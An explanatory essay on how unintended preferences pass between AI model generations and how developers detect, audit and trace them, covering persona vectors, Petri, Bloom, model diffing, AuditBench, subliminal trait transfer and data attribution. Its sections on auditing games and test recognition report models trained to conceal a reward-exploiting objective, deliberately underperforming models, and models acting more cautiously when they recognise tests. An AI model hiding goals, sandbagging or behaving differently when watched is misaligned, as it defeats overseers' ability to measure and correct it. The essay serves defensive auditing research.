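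The first way preferences could pass from one model generation to the next is through training data. Developers train new models on older models' answers and reasoning, and on web text that describes how named assistants behave. According to Forethought, experiments have found that traits can pass through filtered data, as happened with the liking for Catholicism. Values may therefore pass to new models even if developers keep most of this material because it led to correct solutions.

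Institutions add to this inertia because changing a model's behaviour requires lawyers, researchers and executives to agree again. It may also mean rebuilding training procedures and giving up behaviour that has been tested in billions of conversations. Users get used to a model's manner, which according to Forethought is why OpenAI found it hard to drop GPT-4o. Other companies write software that relies on a model refusing certain requests. Public expectations can also become norms. If everyone expects assistants to be impartial about politics, a company that makes a partial one will attract protest, so this kind of inertia may often protect good behaviour.

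Most of these forces would maintain a trait rather than amplify it, since they favour whatever the last release did. They mainly protect behaviour that people know about, but they could still preserve an unintended preference, for example if a developer treats every difference between a new model and the old one as a fault. Forethought points out that user habits can't lock in behaviour in uses that don't exist yet.

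Forethought concedes that developers can probably train away narrow, easily noticed behaviours by creating examples of the opposite, but it expects abstract attitudes and goals to be harder to remove. OpenAI's filter for the creature words has the same limit. The essay contains no measurements, though, and Forethought says the effect of inertia through data is hard to estimate.

### Models that build their successors

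A model that helps to build its successor can influence it in several of these ways at once. Forethought thinks almost all current models probably train on some synthetic data, and the Trinity and Olmo 3 models trained on large amounts of it. Models now also help to find the causes of unwanted traits, as Codex did when it helped to trace the creature words.

Forethought describes an extreme version, in which each model designs the next within weeks. The people in charge might then keep the old behavioural targets only because they had no time to reconsider them. People disagree about whether progress could become that fast. AI might also make the targets easier to rewrite, though people would hesitate to use an AI for this if they suspected it of opposing them.

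When an older model helps train its successor, its preferences could spread, but the amount of work it does is not evidence that they have. A model can write most of a training program without affecting its successor's preferences, while one that only ranks answers could affect them considerably. A model might in principle use this work to protect its own values deliberately, but selection can strengthen a trait without any model intending it. To measure transmission, a developer could give the same work to two versions of the older model that differ in a single preference, train one successor with each version's help, and compare the successors.

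## Detecting a preference in a model and across releases

To compare a preference in two successors, a developer needs a reliable way to measure it, and can only measure a preference that someone has thought of. Discovering an unknown preference is therefore a separate task from tracking a known one. OpenAI, for example, began counting uses of "goblin" only after a researcher happened to notice the word.

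### Tracking a known trait

Tracking a preference across releases requires using the same set of prompts for every release. Some should be forced choices, because a program can score the answers without a judge. For example, the model could choose between two tasks, shown in both orders to control for position bias. Other prompts should be open-ended requests, because forced choices alone could miss a verbal habit such as GPT-5.5's goblin metaphors.

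The developer runs the whole set on every checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights), including those from the end of pretraining and of each later stage. It should also keep system prompts, sampling temperature and reasoning effort the same, because changing any of them can shift a model's choices. If the developer stores the answers, it can check models it no longer runs for traits discovered later.

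The developer then needs to compare each release with both the previous release and a fixed early model. Suppose the developer flags a release when a trait's score rises by 15 points, the threshold Roe and colleagues used for amplification. The scores below are invented.

| Release | Trait score | Change from previous release | Change from fixed reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (reference) | 40 | – | – |
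| 2 | 44 | +4 | +4 |
| 3 | 48 | +4 | +8 |
| 4 | 52 | +4 | +12 |
| 5 | 56 | +4 | +16 |

Four consecutive rises of 4 points don't trigger the release-to-release check, but they add up to 16, so the comparison with the reference triggers an alert at the fifth release. The release-to-release check is still useful for sudden changes. If a score fell from the reference value of 40 to 28 and then rose to 44, that check would show a rise of 16 points, while the comparison with the reference would show only 4.

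A lower threshold would catch small rises sooner, provided that the developer collects enough answers to tell them from chance. To compare two rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of answers needed from each release is about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}.$$

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which is the chance that the test reports a difference when nothing has changed. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance that the test detects a real rise of the specified size. Detecting a rise from 50% to 54% takes about 2,400 answers per release. Rare habits take more answers. Detecting a rise from 2.0% to 2.5% takes about 13,800 per release, even though the habit has become a quarter more common.

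These answers must be independent. A hundred answers to one prompt reveal little about how the model responds to others. Suppose the developer wants to generalise to new prompts and takes ten answers to each. If answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1, it needs 1.9 times as many answers, or about 26,200. Giving both releases the same prompts offsets some of this increase, because differences between prompts then partly cancel out.

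Errors by the judge further raise the number of answers needed. Suppose a judge recognises 80% of the answers that show the trait and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. A true rise from 2.0% to 2.5% then appears as a rise from 3.56% to 3.95%, and detecting it takes about 37,300 answers. Many of the flagged answers also do not show the trait, so a person should read a sample of them before anyone acts on the result.

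A developer who tracks 100 traits at the 5% level should expect about five false alarms per release. Testing each trait at the 0.05% level would reduce this to one false alarm in about 20 releases, but detecting the rise from 2.0% to 2.5% would then take roughly 32,900 answers. The same answers can be used to test many traits, so tracking 100 traits doesn't require 100 times as many.

General benchmarks cannot replace this kind of tracking. In *Alteron*, Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026) compared four versions of a text classifier by altering the inputs in ten ways and checking whether the classifier's behaviour changed as it should. They found 16 regressions over three updates, 11 of them serious enough to block a release, and report that common updates can cause such changes while overall performance holds up. An assistant is much more complex than a classifier and has many more ways to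 change without lowering its benchmark scores.

### Persona vectors

A developer with access to a model's activations can also track a trait internally. Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors for this purpose, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) outlines their method. It starts from a plain-language description of the trait and automatically produces two contrasting groups of examples, one that shows the trait and one that doesn't. The vector is the difference between the model's average activations on the two groups:

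$$v=\bar h_{\text{trait}}-\bar h_{\text{contrast}}.$$

To track the trait, the developer gives a later model the same prompts and measures how far its activations have moved along $v$ from the earlier model's. The developer can check that the direction influences behaviour by adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations, which should strengthen the trait, or subtracting it, which should weaken the trait. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, caution that this intervention may work through several features at once, so success doesn't show that the vector represents only the intended trait.

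The vector may also stop fitting the model as training continues. According to Barez and colleagues, a probe trained at one checkpoint becomes less accurate at another because the model's internal features drift. Suppose an early model represents a preference along the direction (1, 0) with a strength of 5. If further training turns that direction to (0.8, 0.6), a preference of the same strength produces activations of (4, 3). Measured along the old vector, the strength is only 4, so the preference appears to have weakened by a fifth. If the successor comes from a different base model, the old vector may be meaningless there.

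Vo and colleagues also used a difference in averages to build their owl direction, and its score followed the model's behaviour only loosely through repeated finetuning. The score could be used to detect a preference that some prompts no longer brought out, but it would have been a poor estimate of how often users encountered that preference. A developer should therefore recalculate such a direction for each release and check its score against the model's answers.

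### Agents that look for unknown traits

Persona vectors require someone to describe the trait first. To find traits that nobody has described, developers increasingly use other models as auditors. Anthropic used such agents to test its Claude 4 models, then released Petri, a similar open-source tool, in October 2025. In Petri, an auditor model receives a short description of a scenario, called a seed instruction, and develops it into a conversation with the model under test, playing the user and simulating any tools. The auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception and sycophancy.

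Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a version with 181 seed instructions. Two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each ran all of them on every model, and three judges from different developers scored the resulting 362 transcripts per model. Petri 3.0 followed in May 2026. Anthropic handed the project to an independent nonprofit at the same time, according to Mitchell's *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (2026). The new version lets researchers adjust the auditor and the tested model separately. Anthropic says it has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

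Petri searches broadly, but its seeds and scores mainly concern misaligned behaviour, so a harmless preference could appear in many transcripts without raising any score. A developer interested in such preferences would have to write seeds that allow them to appear, for example by letting the model choose the subject.

Bloom, a companion tool now integrated with Petri, measures a behaviour once someone has identified it. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages. An agent first studies a description of the behaviour and any examples. It then invents scenarios that might bring the behaviour out, plays them through with the tested model, and passes the transcripts to a judge. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10 for the behaviour.

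To validate Bloom, the researchers used system prompts to give Claude models ten quirks and compared each prompted model with the same model without the prompt. Bloom distinguished the two for nine of the ten quirks. On a separate set of 40 transcripts, the scores of the best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, correlated with human scores at 0.86. The researchers had partly tuned the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of Claude models, which gave this judge an advantage.

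The choice of auditor can change the result substantially. One quirk made the model increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. When GPT-5 played the user, the average scores of the quirky and ordinary models differed by only about 1 point, compared with about 6 for the other auditors. A developer who upgrades the auditor between releases could mistake the auditor's improvement for growth in the trait. Bloom also generates new scenarios each time and adapts to the model's replies. Gupta and colleagues offer a fixed mode with identical single prompts, which is better for comparing releases.

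### Comparing two models

A developer with two releases can look for differences between them instead of auditing each one separately. Researchers call this model diffing. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested a method that needs only the models' answers. They gave both models the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations. A language model listed the differences between the two answers to each prompt, and a program grouped similar differences. A language model then summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "the newer model uses more tables".

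The researchers tested each hypothesis on 500 new prompts, using a judge that could decide that neither model's answer showed the behaviour. A hypothesis's frequency is the share of prompts on which the behaviour appeared, and its accuracy is the share of those cases in which the behaviour was stronger in the model the hypothesis named. In a Qwen model finetuned on risky financial advice, the hypothesis about harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, or 17 of the 500 prompts. A single score combining the two measures could have made the hypothesis look unreliable when the behaviour was only rare.

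Kempf and colleagues also compared two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found changes that Google had not documented. The share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. Direct counts confirmed both increases. Because nobody planted these changes, they are better evidence that the method works on ordinary releases than any experiment with a planted trait, though changes in formatting are easy to see.

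The method failed on a Gemma model finetuned to assume that the user was a woman. It detected that the model's answers were shorter and worse, which was a real side effect of the finetuning, but it missed the assumption. The assumption was relevant to few of the prompts, and the model rarely revealed it even in response to those.

Comparing probabilities can reveal changes too slight to show in the answers. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a method that compares the probabilities two models give to every possible next token, even on text unrelated to the behaviour in question. Suppose that at some point in a text, the older model gives "goblin" a probability of one in 100,000 and the newer one gives it one in 10,000. Neither would be likely to write the word in a thousand attempts, but comparing the probabilities would show the tenfold increase. When a finetuned model had learned two topics,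 the method could separate them.

This approach requires access to the full probabilities, which commercial services rarely provide. It may also favour superficial differences. When Kempf and colleagues looked for the tokens two models disagreed on most, they mainly found differences in formatting. Researchers can also compare activations, but feature drift can produce false positives, because a feature that has only moved may look like one that has appeared or vanished.

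### How often auditors find a planted behaviour

Researchers can test auditors with an auditing game, in which one group plants a behaviour in a model and challenges others to find it without telling them what it is. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward, then to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found it. With so few teams, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The outcome can also depend on how much access auditors have to the model. In another game, by Taylor and colleagues, teams that could only send prompts and read answers failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

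Human investigators can't repeat a test once they know the secret, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a hidden loyalty to Russia and scepticism about AI regulation. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, making 896 investigations per set. It could always chat with the model, and it made ten guesses after each investigation. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

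| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many automatically generated texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many automatic prompts for the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many automatically generated openings for the model's own answer | 51.6% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

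The three best tools work by taking the model out of its role as an assistant or by writing part of its response for it. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. When the model had to write a user's message, it invented users who worked there, and the agent investigated this clue. Without this tool, the agent rarely found the behaviour.

Tools that examine activations helped less on average, though they helped a lot in some cases. On models that had learned the scepticism about regulation from documents describing it, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 of 16 with generated openings.

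Agents also missed or misread good evidence. In two-thirds of the runs where they had a basic text-completion tool, they never used it. Petri's transcripts clearly showed a model becoming steadily more enthusiastic, but agents mistook this for sycophancy. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, which misled agents.

How a model learned the behaviour mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over all tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and in 22.2% of runs on the hardest, which had learned it from example conversations and were then penalised for confessing. A successor that learns from its predecessor's answers acquires traits more like the second group did, though it would not normally be trained to hide them.

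### False discoveries

These hit rates don't account for false positives. An agent that makes ten guesses can succeed even if nine are wrong, and the benchmark doesn't report how often agents claim to find a planted behaviour in a model that has none. Some guesses counted as wrong may also describe real quirks, because Llama had some before anyone planted anything.

In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported patterns that aren't real, for several auditing strategies, some based on the methods in *AuditBench*. The agents had to find patterns such as the kinds of dish for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, or the prompts that lead an image generator to draw too many cats of one colour. The researchers then tested each reported pattern on 100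 new queries. The false discovery rate ranged from about 0.4 for the best strategy to about 0.95 for the worst.

A statistical filter can reduce this rate. For each pattern, the developer collects new answers and calculates an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 if the pattern isn't real and grows as evidence for it accumulates. The filter ranks $K$ patterns by e-value and reports the top $k$, choosing the largest $k$ for which

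$$k\,E_{[k]}\ge \frac{K}{\alpha}.$$

Here $E_{[k]}$ is the $k$-th largest e-value and $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable false discovery rate. Suppose an agent proposes ten patterns, $\alpha$ is 0.1, and the three largest e-values are 50, 40 and 35. The threshold is $10/0.1 = 100$. The top pattern gives $1 \times 50 = 50$ and the top two give $2 \times 40 = 80$, but the top three give $3 \times 35 = 105$, so the filter reports all three. The filter works even when the patterns are related, as a liking for jokes and a liking for metaphors might be.

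The filter brought false discoveries down to about the chosen limit, but the strategies also made 36% fewer true discoveries on average for the same number of queries. Part of the problem is that the developer must fix $K$ in advance. If the developer in the example had allowed for 20 patterns, the threshold would have been 200 and the filter would have reported nothing. Madras and colleagues therefore designed DISCO, which counts only the patterns that the agent actually tests. To keep the guarantee valid, DISCO limits what the agent learns about the results while the agent is still choosing what to test. It found more real patterns than comparable methods with the same limit on false discoveries.

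The guarantee covers only the kind of prompt used in the test, so a pattern found in answers about recipes may not appear in answers to other kinds of prompt. Once a pattern passes the test, the developer can add it to the tracked set and look for it in the stored answers of older releases.

### Models that recognise tests

Many capable models can recognise when they are being tested, and may then behave more cautiously. This especially complicates comparisons between releases, because the ability can improve. Suppose a model flatters users in 30% of ordinary conversations but in only 10% of those it recognises as tests. If one release recognises 10% of the tests and the next recognises 50%, the measured rate falls from 28% to 20%, although users get as much flattery as before.

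Anthropic tried to make Petri's scenarios more realistic by rewriting seed instructions and adding a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for revision. On Claude models, these changes produced a median relative drop of 47.3% in how often models said they were being tested. Anthropic counted only stated suspicions and says it has no concrete evidence about whether models recognized tests without saying so. Dish, an add-on for Petri 3.0, runs tests with the system prompt and surrounding software that the model has in real use.

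Making a test more realistic can also change what it measures. Some models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative in the revised scenarios, probably because they overlooked opportunities that the old versions had made obvious. Developers who improve their tests should therefore run the new versions on older models too, or the change in the test will look like a change in behaviour. They should also keep some prompts private, because later models may train on published ones. Models recognising that they are being tested is probably less of a problem for harmless tastes, which they have little reason to suppress.

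### Shared biases and natural traits

A model used as a judge can miss a trait that it shares. A judge that likes a certain tone, for example, may not regard it as flattery. If the developer replaces the judge with each release, the judge's standard can drift along with the models it scores. Petri uses judges from three companies, which helps against biases specific to one developer but less against a preference for model-written text, which models from different companies seem to share. Forced choices, word counts and human ratings of a sample don't depend on a judge model. The developer can also have one unchanged judge score old and new answers together, without telling it which release wrote them.

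A comparison can miss a trait that the reference model also has. Bloom failed on only one of the ten quirks, self-promotion, and Gupta and colleagues found from the transcripts that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the one they had told to do so. Comparing a model with an early release measures only what has changed since that release, so a preference that came from pretraining could be strong in every model of a series without showing up in this comparison. Developers are more likely to notice it if they also compare against models from other families and answers written by people.

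Success with planted traits may also overstate how well these tools would find natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that finetuning for one narrow behaviour changes a small and easily interpreted part of a model's activations, so their models may be easier to audit than models whose tendencies arose more diffusely. They cite research by Minder and colleagues in which an agent that compared activations before and after such finetuning inferred its subject much better than agents that only used prompts. On the other hand, Sheshadri and colleagues' models had learned not to confess, while a model with an accidental liking for abstract questions may show it to anyone who offers it a choice. Developers could test the tools on natural traits by giving auditors an old model whose habit was discovered later, such as GPT-5.4. The auditing model's training data would need to end before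 that discovery.

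## Tracing a preference to rewards and data

After confirming that a model has an unintended preference, a developer still has to find the cause, which could be a reward, a set of examples, an older model that wrote or rated those examples, or a tendency from pretraining. Most tracing methods only narrow down the possible causes, and confirming one requires retraining.

### From a symptom to a cause

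The developer first looks for the conditions under which the preference is strongest by running the same tests with different system prompts, on different subjects, and on the checkpoints saved after each training stage. If the preference is absent after SFT and present after DPO, the DPO pairs are the most likely source. Changing only the system prompt can show that the prompt brings out the behaviour, but not that training under that prompt created it.

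The next step is to compare rewards for outputs with and without the trait, within the same task. A consistent gap shows only a correlation. Editing the trait into and out of responses, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, can show whether the trait itself raises the score. Even if it does, the developer may have used the reward too rarely for it to affect the model.

A search of the training data shows how often the trait appears, whether it is more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones, and which models wrote those responses, but this evidence is also only correlational.

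Retraining a model without the suspected cause tests whether it produced the preference. OpenAI took the earlier steps with the creature words but doesn't describe retraining without the suspected cause. If the suspected cause is a set of 30,000 examples, removing it also shortens training, so the comparison run should leave out 30,000 random examples. If a trait's rate varies between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, detecting a drop of 5 points with 80% power takes about six runs with the suspected cause and six without.

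A trait can persist after a developer removes a suspected cause from training, even if that cause contributed to it. If either of two rewards is enough to make the model optimistic, removing only one changes little. The developer can then remove both, or add the suspected cause to a training run that doesn't otherwise produce the trait and see whether it appears.

### Finding out what raters favour

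Comparing rewards for a trait requires knowing which trait to look for. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding what raters favour without listing features in advance. It turns each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtracts one embedding from the other in each pair of responses. A sparse autoencoder then breaks these differences into 32 features, of which about four are active in a typical pair.

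A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the responses, for example "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the results don't match its activity. Finally, they estimate how each feature relates to the raters' choices:

$$P(a \text{ chosen over } b)=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\,\ell).$$

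Here $z_j$ is the difference in feature $j$ between the responses, $\ell$ is the difference in length, and $\beta_j$ measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice between responses of equal length.

The researchers analysed seven collections of comparisons, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. The table shows some of the features they found and how each one changes a response's predicted win rate.

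| Collection | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |
| Community Alignment | Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 points |

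The sustainability result shows how an unintended preference could arise. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since most of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these choices could still learn to penalize mentions of sustainability where they are relevant. The datasets also conflict. Flippant jokes make a response more likely to win on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in HH-RLHF, so a developer who mixes the datasets can't easily predict the result.

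The features account for about two-thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing, so the method may miss some preferences. An earlier method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), prompts a language model to turn comparisons into written principles. In tests by Movva and colleagues, the new method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences. These included the dislike of refusals on LMArena, which the older method missed. A more recent paper, *From Weights to Words* (2026), is about expressing and editing a preference model's inferences in natural language.

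Movva and colleagues stress that their features are correlations, but they tested one by changing labels. Raters on LMArena often chose an unsafe answer over a refusal, and a reward model trained on their choices picked the safe answer in only 8.9% of safety tests, compared with 25% for guessing. After the researchers reversed the 1,000 labels where this feature was strongest, the reward model picked the safe answer in 46.2% of safety tests and did no worse on the other tests. Those labels therefore affected the reward model, although the experiment did not train an assistant with it. The same analysis works when an AI judge supplies the labels, because it needs only the pairs of answers and the choices between them.

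### Why filters miss a trait

A filter that uses a language model can recognise hints that a keyword list misses, but it usually reads one example at a time, so it can miss a pattern that is only detectable across many examples. Suppose a teacher model that prefers owls writes the digit 7 in 11% of positions instead of 10%. In a sequence of ten digits, the expected number of sevens rises from 1.0 to 1.1, which no reader would notice. Across 30,000 digits it rises from 3,000 to 3,300, an increase of almost six standard deviations. A count of sevens would detect that increase, but it wouldn't reveal any connection to owls.

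In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to love lions and had it continue lists of human names. A check against a fixed vocabulary ruled out animal names but let through "Lionel" and "Leo". GPT-4.1 then screened the remaining lists under a very strict threshold and rejected 78% of them, which removed both names completely. Student models trained on the lists that passed both checks still acquired the preference, as they did with the eight other animals.

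### A search that needs no named trait

Egan and colleagues first showed that animal preferences can pass through eight kinds of task that researchers had not used for this before. Five involve continuing lists of names, colours, chemical elements, minerals or musical instruments. The others are mathematical reasoning, common-sense reasoning and summarising the news. Transfer occurred in every task but varied widely. A liking for whales passed on almost completely through news summaries, while a liking for giraffes did not pass on at all. In the two reasoning tasks, the preference was weak unless the test questions also asked for reasoning.

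Together with number sequences and computer code, this gave them ten datasets per animal. Their method doesn't identify which examples carry the trait. Instead, it looks for a change in the weights that training on all the datasets has in common. The researchers finetune a separate copy of the base model on each dataset and record the change in its weights, $\Delta_j$. They assume that the teacher's trait affects every update by a similar amount, while useful skills affect some updates much more than others. The estimated trait direction is

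$$\hat u\propto S^{-1}\bar\Delta,$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average update and $S$ records how much the updates vary in each direction.

For example, suppose the updates move by an average of 1 along a direction for loving owls, with a variance of 0.01, and by an average of 5 along a direction for following the required format, with a variance of 4. The average update points mostly towards formatting. Dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for owls and 1.25 for formatting, so the estimate points almost entirely towards owls. This division works if the two directions are perpendicular and the updates vary independently along them.

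To test the method, Egan and colleagues estimated the direction from nine datasets and removed it from the update for the tenth:

$$\Delta_{\text{new}}=\Delta-\alpha\,(\Delta\cdot\hat u)\,\hat u.$$

Setting $\alpha=1$ removes everything along the direction. In the tasks examined, some value of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 removed the animal preference while preserving task performance. A developer can find out what a direction means by setting $\alpha$ much higher, which reverses and exaggerates the change. At values of roughly 5 to 8, the models mentioned the animal even when answering unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is. They also named it when asked which animal they disliked, so this test is better at identifying the subject of a preference than at showing whether the model is for or against it.

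The researchers plot these results as curves for each task and animal but don't report an overall success rate or a false alarm rate. False alarms matter because the method always returns some direction, even if the teacher has no unwanted trait. Egan and colleagues therefore describe it as a screening procedure whose result a person has to interpret. Once someone has identified the trait, they also need a test for it to choose the right $\alpha$.

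All the evidence comes from one model, Qwen2.5-7B, trained with rank-8 adapters. The researchers planted each preference with the same system prompt in every task. A real teacher has many consistent habits, including harmless ones such as a polite tone, and a single direction could mix several of them. The method could also fail for a preference that helps with the tasks. For example, a liking for careful explanations might grow along with mathematical skill and be hard to separate from it.

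### Estimating the effect of each example

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. The exact way to find out would be to retrain the model without that example, which is impossible for millions of examples. Influence functions approximate the result with gradients, the directions in which a small change to the weights alters the loss fastest:

$$I(x_{\text{train}},x_{\text{test}})=g_{\text{test}}^{\top}H^{-1}g_{\text{train}}.$$

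Here $g_{\text{train}}$ and $g_{\text{test}}$ are the gradients for a training example and for the behaviour in question, and $H$ describes the curvature of the loss. Without $H$, the score is the dot product of the two gradients. If $g_{\text{test}}=(2,1)$, a training example with the gradient (1, 1) scores 3 and promotes the behaviour, one with (1, −2) scores 0, and one with (−1, 0) scores −2 and discourages it.

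Each gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights, so storing gradients takes a large share of the resources attribution needs. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, compress the gradients and report that this cuts storage by up to a factor of 20. They built an index for a 70-billion-weight model and 3.8 million finetuning examples, which lets researchers run new queries without recomputing the training gradients. *dattri-LLM* (2026) describes a software library that ran attribution on Olmo 3 7B, but its accuracy check used only 512 short training sequences. Researchers have made attribution practical for large models faster than they have been able to verify its accuracy on them.

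The training examples with the highest attribution scores may not resemble the behaviour. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, then checked whether attribution found those sentences. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the pattern or fact. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that simple keyword search can do better than gradient methods on some benchmarks and worse on others. And when thousands of examples each carry a faint trace of a trait, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so its score is little guide to the group's effect.

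Retraining can show whether the scores are useful anyway. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, finetuned Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of harmful career advice, after which it gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained, 12 times for each selection. Removing a random fifth made almost no difference, removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. A safety classifier rated all the examples harmful, but removing those it rated most harmful had no significant effect. The scores worked best on the model used to calculate them, so a developer who changes the base model should calculate them again.

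### A trace through 378,341 comparisons

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) investigated a behaviour that nobody had planted. Olmo 2 7B refused harmful requests after SFT, but after DPO it sometimes complied if the request included a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". The DPO data consisted of 378,341 pairs of responses written by twenty language models and graded by GPT-4o.

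The researchers represented each pair by a difference in activations, much as persona vectors represent a trait:

$$v_d=\bar h(\text{chosen})-\bar h(\text{rejected}).$$

They calculated a similar vector for the behaviour from compliant and refusing answers to 150 prompts, then ranked the pairs by how closely their vectors aligned with it. Excluding retraining, ranking all the pairs cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for a language model that read the responses. Many of the top-ranked pairs contained a harmful request for which GPT-4o had graded compliance above refusal.

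| Change to the DPO data | Harmful answers | Maths score | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 72.5 | 6.8% |
| Removed 30,000 random pairs | 6.7% | 72.0 | 8.8% |
| Removed the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 2.9% | 72.9 | 9.2% |
| Reversed 30,000 random pairs | 5.0% | 68.5 | 10.8% |
| Reversed the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 1.7% | 68.2 | 11.2% |
| Removed four source models | 1.2% | 74.2 | – |

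Removing the top-ranked pairs reduced harmful answers much more than removing random ones, which is good evidence that those pairs contributed to the behaviour. Reversing random pairs also reduced harmful answers, so choosing the right pairs explains only part of the drop from 7.6% to 1.7%. The lower maths score is a side effect of reversing so many pairs, since it fell just as much when the pairs were random. The refusal figures are less certain, with standard errors of almost 2 points.

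Xiao and Aranguri's error margins for harmful answers reflect differences between prompts, not between training runs. Removing random sets of 3,000, 12,000 and 30,000 pairs gave harmful-answer rates of 6.8%, 8.2% and 6.7%, so differences of about a percentage point may be noise. No ranking method was best throughout. When they removed only 3,000 pairs, both the gradient method and the language model did better than the activation method.

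The same vectors can reveal changes that nobody has identified beforehand. Xiao and Aranguri grouped user prompts and training pairs whose vectors matched, and found that DPO had also taught the model to put section titles in bold and to give longer replies to greetings such as "Hi". These habits are more like ordinary unintended preferences than compliance with harmful requests, but the researchers tested only the harmful behaviour by retraining.

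### What each remedy interrupts

| Remedy | What it interrupts | What it can leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| Change the reward | Selection for the trait in later training | The habit in existing weights and stored answers |
| Filter or regenerate examples | Copying of signs that the filter detects | Hidden patterns and any reward that favours the trait |
| Change the teacher | Copying from that model | Traits the new teacher shares, plus its own |
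| Add human data | Part of the dependence on earlier models | Human writers' and raters' preferences |
| Add a prompt instruction | Display of the trait where the prompt applies | The preference in the weights |

If the reward caused the preference, the most direct remedy is to change the reward. This can introduce new errors, as it did for lists and flattery when Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models. If the model has already learned the preference, the developer also has to restart from weights that lack it or train against it.

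Filtering changes the data but not the reward, so a model trained on clean examples can relearn the habit in reinforcement learning. Filtering can also make a model worse, as it did when Paulo and colleagues removed the least influential fifth of their examples, even though every example was harmful. Unlike deletion, regenerating the rejected answers keeps the same range of prompts in the data. But if the same teacher writes the new answers, they may carry the same hidden patterns.

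Subliminal transfer is much weaker when the teacher and student have different starting weights, although the teacher can still pass on visible habits. Xiao and Aranguri got their lowest rate of harmful answers by removing four source models, which did not hurt the maths score. Removing models also discards everything else they contributed, and a developer with only one or two teachers has less freedom to remove any.

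Human text in the training data dilutes text written by earlier models, but a small share of it may not stop a trait that an AI judge keeps favouring. Human ratings can also add unwanted preferences, as when LMArena users vote against refusals. A developer who replaces AI judges with people should examine the human ratings in the same way as the AI ratings.

A prompt instruction, such as OpenAI's ban on creature words in Codex, is quick and easy to add, which makes it useful for a model that is already deployed. But if the same model later writes training data without the instruction, the next generation can learn the habit from that data.

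### Records of data and ancestry

Many of these tests and remedies depend on records that a developer has to make during training. The record for each example should include the model and version that wrote it, the prompt, the system prompt and the sampling settings. The record for each rating should include the score, the instructions, and the person, judge model or reward that produced the score. Xiao and Aranguri could remove four source models from the data only because it identified the writer of each response.

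The record should also include each teacher's ancestry. If model B learned from model A's answers, removing those answers from the next training set does not remove any traits B has already acquired from them. The record should list every model's starting weights too, because teachers that share a base with the student are the most likely to pass on a trait subliminally.

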